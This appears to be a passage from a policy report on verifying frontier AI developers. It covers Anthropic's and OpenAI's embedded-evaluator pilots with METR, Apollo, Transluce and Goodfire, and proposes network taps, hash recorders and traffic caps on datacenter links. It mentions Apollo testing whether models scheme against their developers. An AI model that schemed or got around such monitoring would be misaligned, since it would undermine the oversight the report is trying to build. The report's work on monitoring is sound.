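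Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly challenge without revealing what was removed. Anthropic said it was discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no Anthropic shares and receiving no Anthropic funding. Paying Faculty seems inconsistent with that standard.

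METR is in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. A tap verifier would probably also have to start with a narrow task.

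Six people is a very small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that METR's team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and would inevitably leave some unread. Random sampling could ease this problem. If each of the 3,000 records in an audit took five minutes to read, six people could finish in about a week. But many of those records would be customers' conversations, which METR isn't allowed to see.

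### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

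The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with it. The three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

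The public accounts don't settle who is right. But a retrofit would depend heavily on employees who can explain how the network really works, and after these dismissals they might hesitate to talk. The agreement should list what staff may tell the verifier and protect anyone who answers questions within those limits.

### OpenAI's November terms

On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behavior; and Goodfire, which develops tools for examining how models work internally. The table combines terms from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) with OpenAI's terms as quoted by thezvi.

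| Assessor | Who gets in | What they see | What they may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information | OpenAI provides computing; fee not reported |
| METR | Team size not reported | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redaction | Not reported |
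| Transluce | Approved staff for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected safety tests | A report on released models only, after redaction | No fee; OpenAI covers computing |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not reported |

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that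 any follow-up on confidential information has to go through OpenAI.

#### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Critics found these terms much narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports her comments and quotes Korbak calling the September promise "an awkward overpromise". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

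Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's pilot looks like contract work.

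Apollo has since criticized its arrangement with OpenAI. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not reach a definite finding.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The company also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It said they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI, in its post announcing the pilots, linked them to its commitments under the White House accord.

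The lack of standards is a difficulty, but it doesn't fully explain the narrow terms, since Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier without a standard to follow. The pilots still improve on OpenAI's 2025 contracts. Transluce can publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it can take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

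### From models and staff to cables

Even when it gives METR employee-level access, Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The uplink carries customer data, and traffic between accelerators can reveal a model's architecture. A tap that stored readable traffic would therefore collect two of the three things that Anthropic withholds from METR. A tap that records only hashes avoids this conflict until an audit.

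A tap would also change who controls the equipment. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI use the company's computers to read its records, but with a tap, the verifier would own some of the equipment on the company's network. The tap would stay in place for years, whereas OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months.

What companies have said about other hardware may indicate how they would react to a tap. In 2025, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that Anthropic's safety policy included sweeping its offices for hidden surveillance devices. The same security team would have to approve a tap, even though it would be declared rather than hidden. Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches and backdoors in its chips, an objection that applies less to a glass splitter outside the chip. More encouragingly, Anthropic helped release FlashProve, which lets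 an outsider check a model's reply without seeing the model.

Embedded evaluators could help combine the two kinds of access. METR has said that outside researchers should ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to an employee's. A team with that access could read wiring plans and traffic logs before anyone installed a device. It could also find out which claims it couldn't settle from the company's logs.

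One such claim may already exist. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has delayed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. An evaluator inside the company could check its schedules and job logs, but would have to trust that they were complete. Meters on the links between pods would provide separate evidence, though Anthropic would need them at every site where it could do the run.

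### Who has to consent

Several parties control something that a retrofit needs. In practice, all of them would have to agree, or at least not object.

| Party | What it controls | What it might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model weights, software and the records needed for replay | Limits on what the evaluation facility can release |
| Building owner | The rooms, power, doors and often the cables | Payment for space, and insurance against damage |
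| Cloud provider | The servers and switches, and traffic from other customers | Proof that the taps can't see those other customers |
| Chip vendor | Repairs, proprietary links and any changes to copper-wired racks | Assurance that it won't have to support altered equipment |
| Customers | Their own messages, and sometimes contracts that forbid logging | Clear notice, and the right to move to an unmonitored service |

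An operator may not need the vendor's formal permission to put a splitter on ordinary fiber, but it is unlikely to install one if it could lose technical support for a $12 million pod. Customers could also undermine the monitoring by moving sensitive work to an untapped site, so the agreement would have to cover whatever service they moved to.

Access could be hard to arrange at Colossus 1, where Anthropic uses the whole site but the landlord is a competing AI developer. Anthropic would have good reason to refuse splitters that the landlord's staff could reach, even if it trusted the verifier. The verifier would then need locks that keep out both companies, which have different interests.

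Google would be simpler to negotiate with because it designs its own accelerators, runs its own cloud and develops its own models. At a site it also owns, only its customers would have to agree separately. But the links inside its TPU pods are among the hardest to tap.

### What to ask for first

The following requests are inferred from these precedents, not from company offers, and are listed roughly from easiest to hardest. The last column is a judgment about whether a large American developer would agree without a legal requirement.

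| Request | Likely objection | What the verifier could concede | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the number of accelerators, power use and rough share of computing spent on training | Rivals could estimate sales and research plans | Accept broad ranges, published six months late, and let an evaluator check the exact figures | Good |
| Show wiring plans and traffic totals to an embedded evaluator | The plans would help a spy | Read them on site, on a company device, and keep no copies | Good |
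| Meter the links between a few pods | Totals reveal a model's size and the pace of training | Learn only whether traffic passed an agreed limit | Fair |
| Cap traffic between pods that serve customers | The company can't switch those pods to training | Let the company choose the pods and remove the cap after giving notice | Fair for a few pods, poor for a site |
| Record hashes at the uplink | Customers' privacy, outages and an outside device in the path of the traffic | Begin with one pod that serves only the company's staff, and keep the hashes on site | Fair for a trial, poor for a site |
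| Replay sampled records in an evaluation facility | The verifier's computers would handle weights and private messages | Begin with a public model and invented conversations | Poor, except as a trial |
| Tap storage and the links between accelerators | Samples could expose training data and model architecture, and a fault could stop a training run | Begin on a test cluster, and destroy the samples after each audit | Very poor |

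The uplink recorder is the first item in the table that would take in the contents of customers' messages. A trial with only employees as users would avoid most of the problems with customers' consent. An FPGA and two transceivers for a one-pod hash recorder would cost about $6,000 at the prices estimated for the reference site. Engineering and security reviews would cost far more, so the verifier could offer to share the results of its attacks on the equipment, much as CAISI shared the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent.

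The table lists a traffic cap before uplink hashes because the cap reveals less, but some companies would prefer the hashes. A company that constantly moves machines between training and serving customers might accept a recorder more readily than a limit on how it uses its pods. The verifier should therefore let the company choose either one, as long as it can support the claim the company wants to make.

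With every request, the verifier should ask for the right to publish what the company refused and why the refusal matters. Transluce already has a similar right at OpenAI. Using this right would not reveal the company's technical secrets, and it would keep people from mistaking a narrow trial for full monitoring.

Internal taps will probably require a law or an agreement between governments. Until then, the verifier could ask companies to fit tap-ready optics at new sites. Fitting them would reveal nothing about the companies' models and wouldn't require letting outsiders into the building.
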